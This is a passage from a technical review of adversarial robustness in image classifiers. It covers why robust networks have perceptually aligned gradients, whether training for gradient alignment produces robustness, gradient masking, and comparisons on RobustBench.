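Without a penalty, the 4 remains. A weak penalty removes some of it, and a moderate one removes nearly all of it. Increasing the penalty further can only shrink the part that the model needs. The off-manifold share stays at zero as that part shrinks, so ρ₂ does not reflect the damage.

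The second argument concerns linear models with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. If part of the weight vector is orthogonal to every training input, it adds to the penalty without changing any prediction on the training data, so the best solution has no such part. A linear model's gradient is its weight vector, so if the data lie in a subspace, the gradient does too, and perturbations orthogonal to that subspace don't change the model's output. Srinivas and colleagues add that inputs uncorrelated with the label get zero weight, but in the lighting example the background pixel is uncorrelated with the label and the best linear model still subtracts it.

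This argument is weaker for real images than it seems. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and only 3,072 pixel values per image, so the images probably span the whole space, leaving no direction strictly outside the data subspace. The variance does differ greatly between directions. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, report that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10, which leaves 5% for the other 2,856. Weight decay shrinks weights most in the low-variance directions, but not to zero.

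### Measuring sensitivity on CIFAR-10

Srinivas and colleagues say they have no rigorous theory of why robust training produces off-manifold robustness, only empirical evidence that it does. To test this, they trained an autoencoder that compresses CIFAR-10 images to 128 numbers and used it to estimate a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image. They then perturbed images by a fixed L2 distance in random directions, either within the tangent space or at right angles to it, and measured how much the ResNet-18's output changed.

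With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive off the manifold than on it. As robust training got stronger, on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant while off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily, until it was the lower of the two. With even stronger training, on-manifold sensitivity also fell and accuracy dropped steeply, as the first argument predicts. The pattern was the same for gradient-norm regularization, randomized smoothing and L2 adversarial training.

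Srinivas and colleagues call the three stages weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness. The LPIPS similarity between input gradients and a diffusion model's score peaked in the middle stage. They conclude that training should not aim for more robustness than the Bayes-optimal classifier has, and they criticise benchmarks that count on-manifold and off-manifold robustness together.

Where the two curves cross, a network's gradient can still lie mostly off the manifold, because there are 2,944 off-manifold directions and only 128 on-manifold ones. If the network responds roughly linearly and is equally sensitive to perturbations of equal length in a typical direction of each kind, about 96% of its squared gradient is off the manifold, as for a random gradient. For ρ₂ to fall to one half, the output has to move about 4.8 times as far for an on-manifold step as for an off-manifold step of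 the same length. The fall in off-manifold sensitivity is therefore good evidence for the direction of the effect, but the crossing indicates much less alignment with the manifold than the definition of ρ₁ suggests.

Bordt and colleagues directly measured how much of the gradient lies along the data manifold, using a dataset whose manifold they knew. They trained a generative model on MNIST and used it to generate new digits, which by construction lie on a 10-dimensional surface in a space of 1,024 pixels. They then divided the length of the gradient's on-manifold part by the length of the whole gradient. This ratio averaged 0.31 for an ordinary network and 0.68 for an adversarially trained one, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector. Squaring these ratios gives the on-manifold share of the squared length, which is roughly 10%, 46% and 1% respectively. Adversarial training greatly increased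 this share, but more than half of the robust network's squared gradient length was still off the manifold.

The two studies disagree about ordinary networks on CIFAR-10. One found them more sensitive to steps off the manifold than to equally long steps along it, which means their gradients are less aligned with the manifold than random vectors are. Bordt and colleagues found that the fraction of the gradient along the manifold was 0.27, somewhat better than the 0.22 expected by chance. They used a different autoencoder and worked with its reconstructions, which lie on its manifold by design, while real photographs generally do not. Such measurements apparently depend on how one estimates the manifold.

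Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, estimated how far attacked images lie from the data manifold by measuring the distance between each image and its autoencoder reconstruction. On all three datasets tested, this distance was smaller for attacks on adversarially trained networks than for attacks on ordinary ones, and stronger adversarial training reduced it further. They conjectured that an ordinary network's decision boundary tilts along directions in which the data vary little, so that a short step off the manifold crosses it, and that robust training removes the tilt. In a toy problem with two Gaussian classes, ordinary training produced this tilt and robust training removed it.

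### The added letter

To test the signal manifold separately, Srinivas and colleagues built images in which they knew which part was the distractor. Each shows an MNIST digit with a letter "A" placed at random above or below it. The letter is the same in every image, so it gives no information about the digit. They added noise to only the digit or only the letter and compared how much the output changed.

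The ordinary ResNet-18 was already less sensitive to noise on the letter, but the adversarially trained one was less sensitive by a much larger factor, and its gradients looked aligned. This supports the view that robust training suppresses the distractor in particular. A similar experiment by Shah and colleagues also supports it, because only robust networks' gradients ignored an uninformative pattern.

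However, this is an easy case because the letter's shape never varies and its appearance is unrelated to the digit's. Natural backgrounds vary, share lighting, blur and colour with the object, and often help to predict what the object is.

### Fragile features that predict the class

Kim and colleagues treat the tilt of the decision boundary as a defect, but in the earlier two-feature example, an optimal classifier had to be sensitive to the low-variance feature because it was as informative as the other. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that real datasets contain many such features. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to the input. The remaining useful features are non-robust, and nothing in ordinary training discourages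 a classifier from using them.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" shows that non-robust features exist by training a network on deliberately mislabelled images. Each CIFAR-10 training image was assigned a random target class, perturbed slightly until an ordinary network classified it as the target, and then labelled as that class. An image that still looked like a dog to a person could therefore be labelled "truck". A new network trained only on these images reached 63.3% accuracy on the ordinary test set, compared with 10% for guessing. In a second version, the target depended on the original class, so a network that relied on the visible content would systematically misclassify the test images. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also predict the class in unaltered images.

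This is a problem for the proposal that gradients look aligned if and only if they lie on the signal manifold. Any pattern that predicts the class is, by definition, part of the signal. If a classifier relies on such a pattern, its gradient can lie on the signal manifold and still look like noise to people.

Srinivas and colleagues partly avoid this by defining the optimal classifier for data with added noise, which hides fragile patterns. The amount of noise then determines which features count as signal.

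The autoencoder has a similar effect in the experiments. A code of 128 numbers cannot reproduce every fine detail of a photograph, so the measurements may count sensitivity to small predictive patterns as off-manifold sensitivity. In that case, the off-manifold account and the fragile-feature account predict the same curves. One could test whether the autoencoder loses such patterns by classifying its reconstructions with an ordinary network. If accuracy were much lower than on the originals, the estimated manifold would be missing features that the network uses.

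Ilyas and colleagues' other main experiment is harder to explain as the removal of off-manifold sensitivity. They started from randomly chosen images and changed each one until a robust network's internal features matched those of a given training image. Each resulting image kept the visible features of the training image, while any fragile patterns came from the unrelated starting image and no longer predicted the label. Ordinary training on these images, without an attack or penalty, produced a substantially robust network, so changing the data can be enough to give robustness.

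Later work qualifies the idea of non-robust features in different ways:

- *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of visible features, such as a cat's whiskers, and not to patterns without meaning. A gradient that followed such parts could be fragile and still lie on the object.
- *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter standard for usefulness: a network should be able to learn good representations from non-robust features alone.
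- *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use such features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of network weights.

Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed for this last possibility.

### Dense mixtures and untrained weights

Two theories of small networks trace the noise in ordinary gradients to the training process. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) assume that each image combines a few features from a large dictionary. They prove that ordinary training of a network with one hidden layer gives each neuron a mostly correct feature plus a faint "dense mixture" of very many others.

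Suppose an image can contain 10,000 features at right angles to each other, and a neuron gives each irrelevant one a weight of 0.02. An image with ten of the irrelevant features, each at strength 1 and with random signs, shifts the neuron by only about 0.06. An attacker who changes all 10,000 by 0.005, an L2 distance of 0.5, shifts it by 1.0. These small weights are harmless on natural images because natural images never contain so many features at once.

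Adversarial training removes the mixture and keeps the rest of the neuron, which is why Allen-Zhu and Li call it purification. In experiments with AlexNet and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, most neurons' weights before and after adversarial training had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 or more, while the similarity to their random starting values was below about 0.2. Purification raised the ResNet-34s' robust accuracy from 0% to more than 42%. If this is right, an ordinary network already contains the visible structure, but the mixture obscures it.

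Purification fits the off-manifold account well, because changing thousands of features at once moves an input away from natural images. But it contradicts the idea that linear models with weight decay show how this works. In Allen-Zhu and Li's setting, the data span the entire space, no linear classifier achieves meaningful robustness, and weight decay does not remove the mixtures.

Melamed and colleagues reach a different conclusion for data that lie exactly on a linear subspace. Each training step changes a neuron's weights by a combination of training inputs, so the component of the weights orthogonal to the subspace keeps its random initial value and adds noise to the gradient. With half of the neurons active and 90% of directions outside the subspace, the gradient's component outside the subspace has a length of at least 0.47 with high probability, however well the network classifies.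 They also prove that, under further assumptions, small perturbations along a single direction can flip the prediction at any point of the subspace.

In this theory, starting from smaller weights reduces the off-subspace gradient, and weight decay multiplies it by (1 − ηλ) at each step, where η is the step size and λ is the decay strength. At the common settings of η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, 60,000 steps would shrink it to 5% of its initial size. In an experiment on MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions, dividing the first layer's initial weights by a constant made the network harder to attack off the subspace but had almost no effect on its robustness within the subspace.

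Image classifiers trained with weight decay are still easy to attack, so untrained weights can't be the main cause of this vulnerability in practice. This is likely because the image manifold is curved, so directions that lead off it at one image run along it at another, and training changes the weights in those directions. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

The course of training also suggests that off-manifold sensitivity builds up during training rather than being left over from the untrained weights. Bordt and colleagues tracked how much of the gradient lay in the tangent space on their generated digits. This share started at chance level, rose quickly, and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented the decline. If untrained weights were the only source of off-manifold sensitivity, the share would decline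 only if the on-manifold gradient shrank.

### Confident regions that fill pixel space

These accounts all concern the network's behaviour near real images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli look at all of pixel space in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as all inputs, natural or not, that it assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample the manifold, they started from random noise and followed the gradient of the class's log-probability until the network was confident enough. They then measured how many directions the samples spread over.

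In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the region of inputs assigned to a class had about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural images of one class had about 10. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with so many dimensions passes close to every image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have regions with fewer dimensions, but even the most robust network's had about 250.

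The samples were recognisable only for a few classes in the most robust networks. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, samples for deer, dog and horse were recognisable, and their dimensions were between 80 and 140. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, no class had recognisable samples, and the lowest dimension was 1,397. But Aggarwal and colleagues saw structure in the gradients at real images even in networks with under 5% robust accuracy at the same budget. Highlighting a real object thus seems to require much less robustness than generating one from noise, so an explanation of highlighting may not account for generation.

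The dimension estimates describe how widely the samples spread, not the region's geometric dimension. The region has full dimension for any network whose confidence varies continuously with the input, because every point in it has a small ball of equally acceptable inputs around it. The estimates also depend on the sampling method. If the starting noise is already close to the region, the gradient steps hardly change it, and the samples keep the noise's spread over all 3,072 dimensions. The reported relation between dimension and distance is therefore partly a result of the sampling method, and it's not clear that high dimension causes fragility.

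Salvatore and colleagues also point to earlier work that found adversarial examples on the data manifold. Off-manifold sensitivity cannot explain those.

### Where the predictions differ

The accounts overlap, and several of the mechanisms could operate in the same network. They disagree most clearly about weight decay and about whether attacks should transfer between independently trained networks:

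| Account | Source of the noise in ordinary gradients | Does weight decay remove it? | Should attacks transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold sensitivity | Directions that the classification loss does not constrain | Yes in linear models | No clear prediction |
| Non-robust features | Fragile patterns that predict the class | Not while they improve accuracy | Yes |
| Feature purification | Dense mixtures that build up in training | No | Yes |
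| Untrained weights | Random initial values | Yes | No |
| Dimensional mismatch | Confident regions that extend through pixel space | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

Attacks made against one network can also fool others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the second set of relabelled images, in which the visible content indicated the wrong class. The better an architecture learned from those images, the more often attacks on the original network also fooled an ordinary network of that design. This favours the two accounts in which networks learn the same fragile directions from the same data.

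One could test this by training 100 ordinary networks from different random starting weights and averaging their log-probability gradients at the same image. If the static comes mostly from noise specific to each network, averaging would shrink it by a factor of about 10, and the result would look more like a robust network's gradient. If it comes from fragile features or dense mixtures that the networks share, the average would still look like static.

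## Does training for aligned gradients make a classifier robust?

Robust training gives a network aligned gradients, so training a network for aligned gradients might also make it robust. To test this fairly, researchers have to produce the alignment without attacking the network during training or copying a network that is already robust, since either could itself make the network robust.

An early method by Chan and colleagues does not meet the second condition. They trained a student network on clean images while pushing its loss gradients to resemble those of an adversarially trained teacher. On CIFAR-10, their best student kept 43.0% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, compared with 45.3% for adversarial training. The squared-difference penalty in their training loss pushes the student to match the length of the teacher's gradients as well as their direction.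 A robust teacher has short gradients, so the student may simply have learned short gradients too.

Another of their results is harder to believe. One teacher was a small network trained on handwritten digits and then adapted to CIFAR-10, where its accuracy was 33.4% without an attack and 0.12% under 20 steps of PGD. Its student nevertheless scored 43.5% under the same attack. The student's accuracy fell from 63.6% at five steps to 56.9% at ten and 43.5% at twenty, and it was still dropping quickly when the measurements stopped. A student of a different teacher fell from 65.0% under a one-step attack to 18.7% under 100 steps.

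### Training the direction of the gradient

Ganz and colleagues avoided robust teachers altogether. For an image x with label y, they minimise

cross-entropy loss + λ · sum over all classes k of [ 1 − cos(gradient of logit k, g(x, k)) ],

where g(x, k) is a target showing how x should change to look more like class k, and λ sets the strength of the alignment term. On CIFAR-10 each image therefore has ten targets. At each training step, the program computes the logit gradients, compares them with the targets, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference. The network never sees a perturbed image.

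Unlike gradient-norm regularization, the alignment term constrains only the gradient's direction. In a linear classifier, direction alone can greatly affect robustness. In the earlier two-feature example, the optimal classifier, with gradient (2, 20), has an accuracy of 92.1% and a robust accuracy of 49.7% at an L2 budget of 0.2. Turning the gradient to (2, 0.2), the direction from one class mean to the other, lowers accuracy to 84.4% but raises robust accuracy to 79.1%. The gradient's length has no effect here because doubling it also doubles the logit gap that an attacker has to close.

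Ganz and colleagues tried four sources of targets:

- **One image.** They pick one training image r of class k, and the target for every image x is r − x.
- **Class mean.** The target is again r − x, but r is the average of all training images of class k.
- **Nearest neighbour.** Here r is the image closest to x, pixel by pixel, within a limited sample from class k.
- **Score-based.** The target is a diffusion model's class score for k minus its score without a class, which by Bayes' rule estimates the gradient of the log-probability of k.

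The first three kinds of target look like two superimposed photographs, while the score-based targets concentrate on the object. Ganz and colleagues obtained both scores from a single diffusion model by adding a label that means "no class".

They computed these scores at the medium noise level described earlier. The classifier takes clean images as input, so the method assumes that this much noise hardly changes the class probabilities.

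A network that matched the one-image targets perfectly would be a poor classifier. If the gradient of a logit pointed towards the same picture r at every point in pixel space, the logit would depend only on the distance to r, and the network would classify photographs by their distances to ten fixed pictures. The trained network was 79% accurate, so its gradients must match the targets only loosely.

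### Results on small images

Ganz and colleagues first checked for alignment by eye, using attacks with a large budget to turn images into other classes. All four kinds of target gave recognisable changes. They then measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack:

| Network and training | Without attack | L2 budget 0.5 | L-infinity budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
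| ResNet-18, one image | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| ResNet-18, class mean | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| ResNet-18, nearest neighbour | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| ResNet-18, score-based | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| ResNet-18, L2 adversarial | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| ResNet-18, L-infinity adversarial | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |
| Vision transformer, ordinary | 80.51% | 0.87% | 0.01% |
| Vision transformer, one image | 78.06% | 15.47% | 0.21% |
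| Vision transformer, score-based | 85.75% | 61.02% | 22.10% |
| Vision transformer, L2 adversarial | 72.81% | 42.99% | 8.13% |

On the ResNet-18, score-based training came within about five points of the robust accuracy of L2 adversarial training, measured at the perturbation budget used in adversarial training. But it lowered accuracy on clean images by 15 points, compared with 7 for adversarial training.

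The vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, did much better with score-based targets than with adversarial training. This is partly because adversarial training works badly on small transformers trained from scratch, as Ganz and colleagues acknowledge. Here it left the network with only 73% accuracy on clean images. Better training recipes exist for transformers. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists one of a different design with 57.58% robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Ganz and colleagues' best transformer at that budget reached 24.62%, with L-infinity adversarial training.

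Score-based training also beat adversarial training on STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training images of 96 by 96 pixels. The ResNet-18 reached 65.96% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, against 46.04% for L2 adversarial training, which needs a lot of data. But the same budget is less demanding on larger images. Spread evenly over all pixel values, it allows a change of about 2.3 grey levels on CIFAR-10 but only 0.8 on STL.

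The advantage disappeared on CIFAR-100, where score-based training reached 29.25% and L2 adversarial training 30.51%. To save computation, Ganz and colleagues used only 10 of the 100 classes in the alignment term at each step. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, score-based targets raised robust accuracy under L2 attack from 2.37% to 25.21%, but there is no adversarially trained network for comparison.

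Against attacks with a larger L2 budget of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, the score-based ResNet-18 kept 30.43% accuracy, while the one adversarially trained with a budget of 0.5 kept 18.81%. Ganz and colleagues note that adversarial training at 1.0 would do better against these attacks but would greatly reduce clean accuracy. The score-based network also did better than the L2 adversarially trained one against five of seven other attacks, which included blurring and loss of contrast.

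The gain is not specific to one network design. At an L2 budget of 0.5, score-based training gave:

| Network | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, score-based training |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 2.50% | 35.79% |
| VGG-13 | 0.11% | 41.49% |
| VGG-16 | 0.20% | 42.03% |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.50% | 35.97% |

The VGG networks are convolutional networks without a ResNet's shortcut connections, and MLP-Mixer uses neither convolutions nor a transformer's attention. All four lost 9 to 12 points of clean accuracy.

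Ganz and colleagues also added the alignment term to adversarial training. For L2 training of a ResNet-18, robust accuracy at the training budget rose only from 60.82% to 61.73%. For TRADES, a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between predictions for clean and attacked images, it rose from 43.54% to 45.78% at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. But this TRADES baseline is weak, since RobustBench lists 53.08% for the original TRADES network, which has the same WideResNet-34-10 design, at nearly the same budget, 7.9/255. The alignment term may have made up for some of this weakness, so the experiment doesn't show that it would improve a well-trained network.

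### Edges and gradient size on ImageNet

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba tested a much simpler target on full-size ImageNet photographs. They trained the network to make the gradient of a logit match the image's edges, computed as the sum of the squared horizontal and vertical changes in brightness. At each step they picked one class at random, favouring classes to which the network gave higher probability, and compared that class's logit gradient with the edge map using cosine similarity.

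They compared this with two other ways to train Swin-B, a vision transformer. One was adversarial training with three-step PGD. The other was gradient-norm regularization with a penalty proportional to

ε · (sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient),

which is, to a first approximation, the most that an L-infinity attack of size ε can raise the loss. All the networks started from an ordinary pretrained one. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. It also gives the average correlation, across the pixels of an image, between the logarithm of the edge strength and the logarithm of two gradient maps. One is the saliency map, which is the largest absolute value of the logit gradient across the three colour channels, and the other is the absolute loss gradient.

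| Training | Without attack | Robust accuracy | Edges and saliency map | Edges and loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Edge alignment | 76.80% | 35.02% | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Gradient-norm regularization | 77.78% | 51.58% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 56.16% | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Edge alignment gave about 60% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take this as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. But of the three robust networks, the edge-trained one has the highest correlation between edges and saliency map and the lowest robust accuracy. Gradient-norm regularization, which has no visual target, did much better, provided the network used smooth activation functions.

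The last column shows that the edge-trained network's loss gradient matches the edges less well than the other two networks' loss gradients do. This makes the ranking less paradoxical, because attacks usually follow the loss gradient. The shift objection may explain why the columns differ. An edge map is the same for every class, so a network can bring all its logit gradients closer to the edges by adding the same function to every logit. This changes neither its loss gradient nor its robustness.

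In the first of two failed versions of the experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried to align the loss gradient itself with the edges, but the similarity was still zero after 27 passes through the data. A likely reason is that edge maps have no negative values. If the gradient matched them, brightening the edge pixels would raise the loss for every image, making the classifier less confident that a cat is a "cat" and that a dog is a "dog".

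They then aligned the saliency map with the edges. This time the training succeeded and the maps looked like the image, but the network was not robust. Because the saliency map discards signs, the gradient could be large at the edges while switching between positive and negative from one pixel to the next. A network with these sign flips could probably also score high on Wang and colleagues' edge-matching measure without being robust. This is a problem for their suggestion that altering a model to raise its score might also make it more robust.

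Alignment does not explain the difference in robustness between the other two networks either. The adversarially trained network was 4.6 points more robust than the gradient-penalised one, although the two had the same edge correlations and their loss gradients on clean images had the same average L2 length (0.31, compared with 28.7 for the ordinary network). As an attack moved away from the clean image, the loss gradient grew faster in the gradient-penalised network. The direction and length of gradients at clean images therefore do not fully determine robustness.

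### Gradients trained on human importance maps

The neural harmonizer uses maps of the regions that people find important for recognising an object, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels. An edge map, by contrast, marks every outline in a photograph, including those in the background. Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Alignment*, trained networks with the harmonizer on ImageNet, where such human maps exist for nearly 200,000 images. The training loss compares the network's gradient map with the human map at several levels of blur. It first rescales both maps to mean zero and standard deviation one, so the gradient's overall size doesn't affect the loss, just as it doesn't affect the cosine.

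Linsley and colleagues found that the smallest attack that changed a network's answer had an average L2 size of 14.69 for a harmonized ResNet-50 and 23.95 for an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network was 14% less accurate on clean images. Attacks on harmonized networks also fell more on the regions people consider important than attacks on any other network did.

These sizes probably overstate robustness, because the attack used only three steps of PGD. Under this attack, a very large network with ordinary training was about as robust as adversarially trained ResNets. Size and ordinary training alone probably don't give so much robustness, since AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of ordinary Swin transformers to 0% in the experiments of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. The harmonized networks need testing with a stronger attack before anyone can compare them with the networks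 of Ganz and colleagues. The human maps also show only which regions are important, so even a perfect match with one wouldn't determine how the pixels should change.

### Gradient masking

Attackers use the gradient to find their perturbations, so any defence that trains the gradient could cause gradient masking, in which following the gradient fails to find a small perturbation that would fool the classifier, even though one exists.

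A ripple like the one that Srinivas and Fleuret described can cause this in the three-pixel classifier. Adding 0.01 · sin(1000 · (x₂ − 0.5)) to the "cat" logit hardly changes its value, but at the image (0.60, 0.50, 0.40) the gradient changes from (3, −2, 1) to (3, 8, 1). A one-step attack with a budget of 0.05 now darkens the second pixel instead of brightening it:

| | Pixels | Logit with ripple | Answer |
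|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.20 | cat |
| Attack that follows the new gradient | 0.55, 0.45, 0.35 | 0.10 | cat |
| The earlier attack | 0.55, 0.55, 0.35 | −0.10 | dog |

The attack fails, but the classifier is as fragile as before. A deep network trained to have certain gradients at its training images could learn ripples of this kind, because they satisfy the alignment loss while barely changing any prediction.

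The earliest attempts seem to have had this problem. Before their work with robust teachers, Chan and colleagues proposed Jacobian adversarially regularized networks, in which a second network pushes the classifier's input gradients to resemble real images. On RobustBench, the CIFAR-10 version has a robust accuracy of 0.26% under AutoAttack.

Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, provide a more recent warning. They trained the loss gradient to point in the same direction as the image, and applied the same idea to the features in the network's first layers. Their CIFAR-10 results depend heavily on the attack:

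| Attack | Accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy, DeepDefense |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, a one-step attack | 53.17% | 77.86% |
| PGD | 24.62% | 74.57% |
| Square Attack | 27.90% | 57.25% |
| APGD, which sets its own step size | 42.52% | 57.82% |
| Targeted APGD | 28.04% | 19.35% |

The budgets may differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are safe. DeepDefense is far ahead except against the attack that targets one wrong class at a time. If the loss gradient is parallel to the image, an attack that follows it mostly changes the contrast, which rarely turns one object into another. Targeted APGD instead follows the differences between logits, which DeepDefense does not train. DeepDefense also did better against Square Attack, which uses no gradients, so masking may not account for the whole gain, though this result does not rule masking out.

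Lin and colleagues also report accuracy under AutoAttack, but those figures can't be right. They list 86.34% for an undefended network whose accuracy fell to 0% under targeted APGD. AutoAttack includes that attack, so it should normally lower accuracy at least as much.

Ganz and colleagues used AutoAttack throughout, so simple masking is unlikely to explain their results. AutoAttack's different losses and gradient-free attack would easily break the three-pixel classifier above. Robust accuracy also fell from 23.97% to 1.92% as the budget grew from 8/255 to 16/255, as expected if the attacks work.

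AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. RobustBench lists a network that keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, so its output changes in jumps as the input changes. Its robust accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack but 7.40% under the same kinds of attack with more random restarts. Another network's robust accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when researchers attacked it with perturbations made for a related network. The leaderboard's maintainers therefore welcome attacks designed for a specific defence (*RobustBench*).

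Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several such checks on their gradient-penalised Swin-B. Doubling the number of attack steps raised the attack's success rate by only 0.02%, and adding other losses raised it by 0.08%. The network's accuracy was 54% under perturbations made for it and 63.59% under perturbations made for the adversarially trained network. Under masking, the transferred perturbations are often the more effective ones. They did not report the same checks for the edge-trained network.

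### What causes the robustness

If masking does not explain the results of Ganz and colleagues, the robustness is real, but alignment may not be its cause. Their loss could also have made the networks smoother, shrunk the networks' gradients, or passed on knowledge from the diffusion model.

Ganz and colleagues found that increasing λ made the gradients more recognisable and the network more robust. This is expected if alignment causes robustness, but a larger λ also strengthens any side effects of the loss. The comparison between target sources has a similar weakness because the best λ differed between them. On the transformer, it was 3 for score-based targets and 0.1 for the others. The gap between 61% and 15% robust accuracy may therefore reflect how strongly each network was trained for alignment as well as the quality of the targets.

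The one-image targets suggest that smooth gradients matter a great deal for robustness. An arbitrary picture of a frog gives little information about how to turn a particular truck into a frog, yet these targets gave the ResNet-18 a robust accuracy of 46.63%, more than the image-specific nearest neighbours did. If two images differ slightly, their targets r − x differ by the same amount, so a network that follows these targets can't have a gradient that fluctuates wildly. The failed saliency-map experiment also suggests that smoothness matters, since its gradients looked like the image but were not smooth, and the network was not robust.

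Training for smoothness can also make a classifier robust, without any target for how its gradients should look. RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 38.50% at a perturbation limit of 8/255 for a ResNet-18 trained with curvature regularization, which penalises changes in the loss gradient close to each training image. The score-based ResNet-18 reached 23.97% at the same limit.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also applied gradient-norm regularization, which penalizes large gradients, to CIFAR-10. A variant of ResNet-18 reached 39.60% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 77.74% accuracy on clean images, the latter about the same as the score-based network. This comparison is not entirely fair to Ganz and colleagues, because the penalty was designed for L-infinity attacks and the training lasted three times as long.

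Neither Ganz and colleagues nor Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report how large the gradients of their alignment-trained networks are. Gradient size alone would be an inadequate measure, because it depends on the scale of the logits. The linear estimate of the distance to the decision boundary that Etmann and colleagues used is a better measure.

A diffusion model can't be necessary for robustness on the ResNet-18, because plain differences between photographs gave 42% to 47% robust accuracy. The diffusion model probably did help the transformer, since score-based training raised its accuracy on clean images from 80.51% to 85.75%, whereas most robust training lowers it. Ganz and colleagues attribute this gain to regularization, meaning that the extra targets keep a flexible network from overfitting a small dataset.

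Alignment may still have its own effect on robustness. Ganz and colleagues illustrate this with points that all lie on a line in a plane, with the two classes alternating along it. The difference between any two points is parallel to the line, so nearest-neighbour targets train the network to ignore movement away from the line, a simple case of off-manifold robustness. This training raised a small network's accuracy from 0% to 75.5% under a PGD attack too small to move a point into the other class's region.

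The following controls would help to separate these explanations:

| Control | Result that would be informative |
|---|---|
| Use a fixed picture of blurred noise as the target for each class | Similar robustness would mean that smooth targets are enough and recognisable content is unnecessary |
| Give each image the score-based targets of another image from its class | Lower robustness would mean that the match to the individual image matters |
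| Penalise gradient size until the estimated distance to the boundary equals that of an aligned network | Similar robust accuracy would mean that alignment adds little beyond this distance |
| Replace the gradient targets with images generated by the same diffusion model | Similar robustness would point to the model's knowledge, not to the gradients |

Alignment may help, but the excessively robust networks of Srinivas and colleagues show that a classifier can be insensitive to small perturbations without it.

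### Diffusion models in the most robust classifiers

The classifiers at the top of RobustBench do not use gradient targets. In April 2026, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 73.71% at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, with 93.68% accuracy on clean images. The network with this result is a very large WideResNet, trained adversarially with 300 million additional synthetic images. On CIFAR-100, the best robust accuracy was 42.66%, from adversarial training with 50 million synthetic images.

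These images come from diffusion models, so such models can clearly help robust training, though not necessarily through their scores. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* describes a third way to use them, in which an adversarially trained classifier also learns to match a diffusion model's internal features. This improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The features alone do not give much robustness. A simple classifier trained on them without adversarial examples resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network, but it was not competitive with adversarially trained classifiers.

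## Do the scores predict robustness across architectures?

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments that train one architecture in several ways and compare the results. Using a score to choose between a ResNet and a vision transformer requires evidence from comparisons across architectures, because a score can correlate closely with robustness within each architecture and still rank the less robust architecture higher.

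### Two correlations that can disagree

Suppose researchers train two architectures, A and B, at three strengths of robust training, and measure an alignment score and robust accuracy for each network:

| Robust training | A: alignment | A: robust accuracy | B: alignment | B: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.20 | 30% | 0.50 | 5% |
| Medium | 0.30 | 40% | 0.60 | 15% |
| Strong | 0.40 | 50% | 0.70 | 25% |

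Within each architecture, the correlation between alignment and robust accuracy is exactly 1. Across all six networks, it is −0.47. In each of the nine pairs of one A network and one B network, the better-aligned network is less robust.

This could happen if B's design gives its gradients structure unrelated to robustness. For example, a network that begins by averaging blocks of neighbouring pixels has the same gradient at every pixel in a block. Its gradient will look smoother than A's however one trains it, and smoothness alone may raise its similarity to a diffusion model's score.

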